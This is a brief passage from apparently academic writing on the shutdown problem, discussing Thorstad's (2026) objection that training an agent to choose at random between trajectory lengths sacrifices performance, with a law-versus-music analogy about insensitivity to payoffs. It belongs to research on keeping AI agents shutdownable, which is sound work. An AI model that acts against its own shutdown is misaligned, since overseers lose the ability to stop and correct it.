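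Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects instead that this training sacrifices performance, because the agent would keep choosing at random even if the longer run offered vastly more coins. That would be unusual for ordinary indecision. Someone torn between careers in law and music might ignore a small rise in the lawyer's salary, but probably not a hundredfold one. If no improvement of any size affects a model's choice, a trained rule is a more likely explanation than options that are hard to compare.
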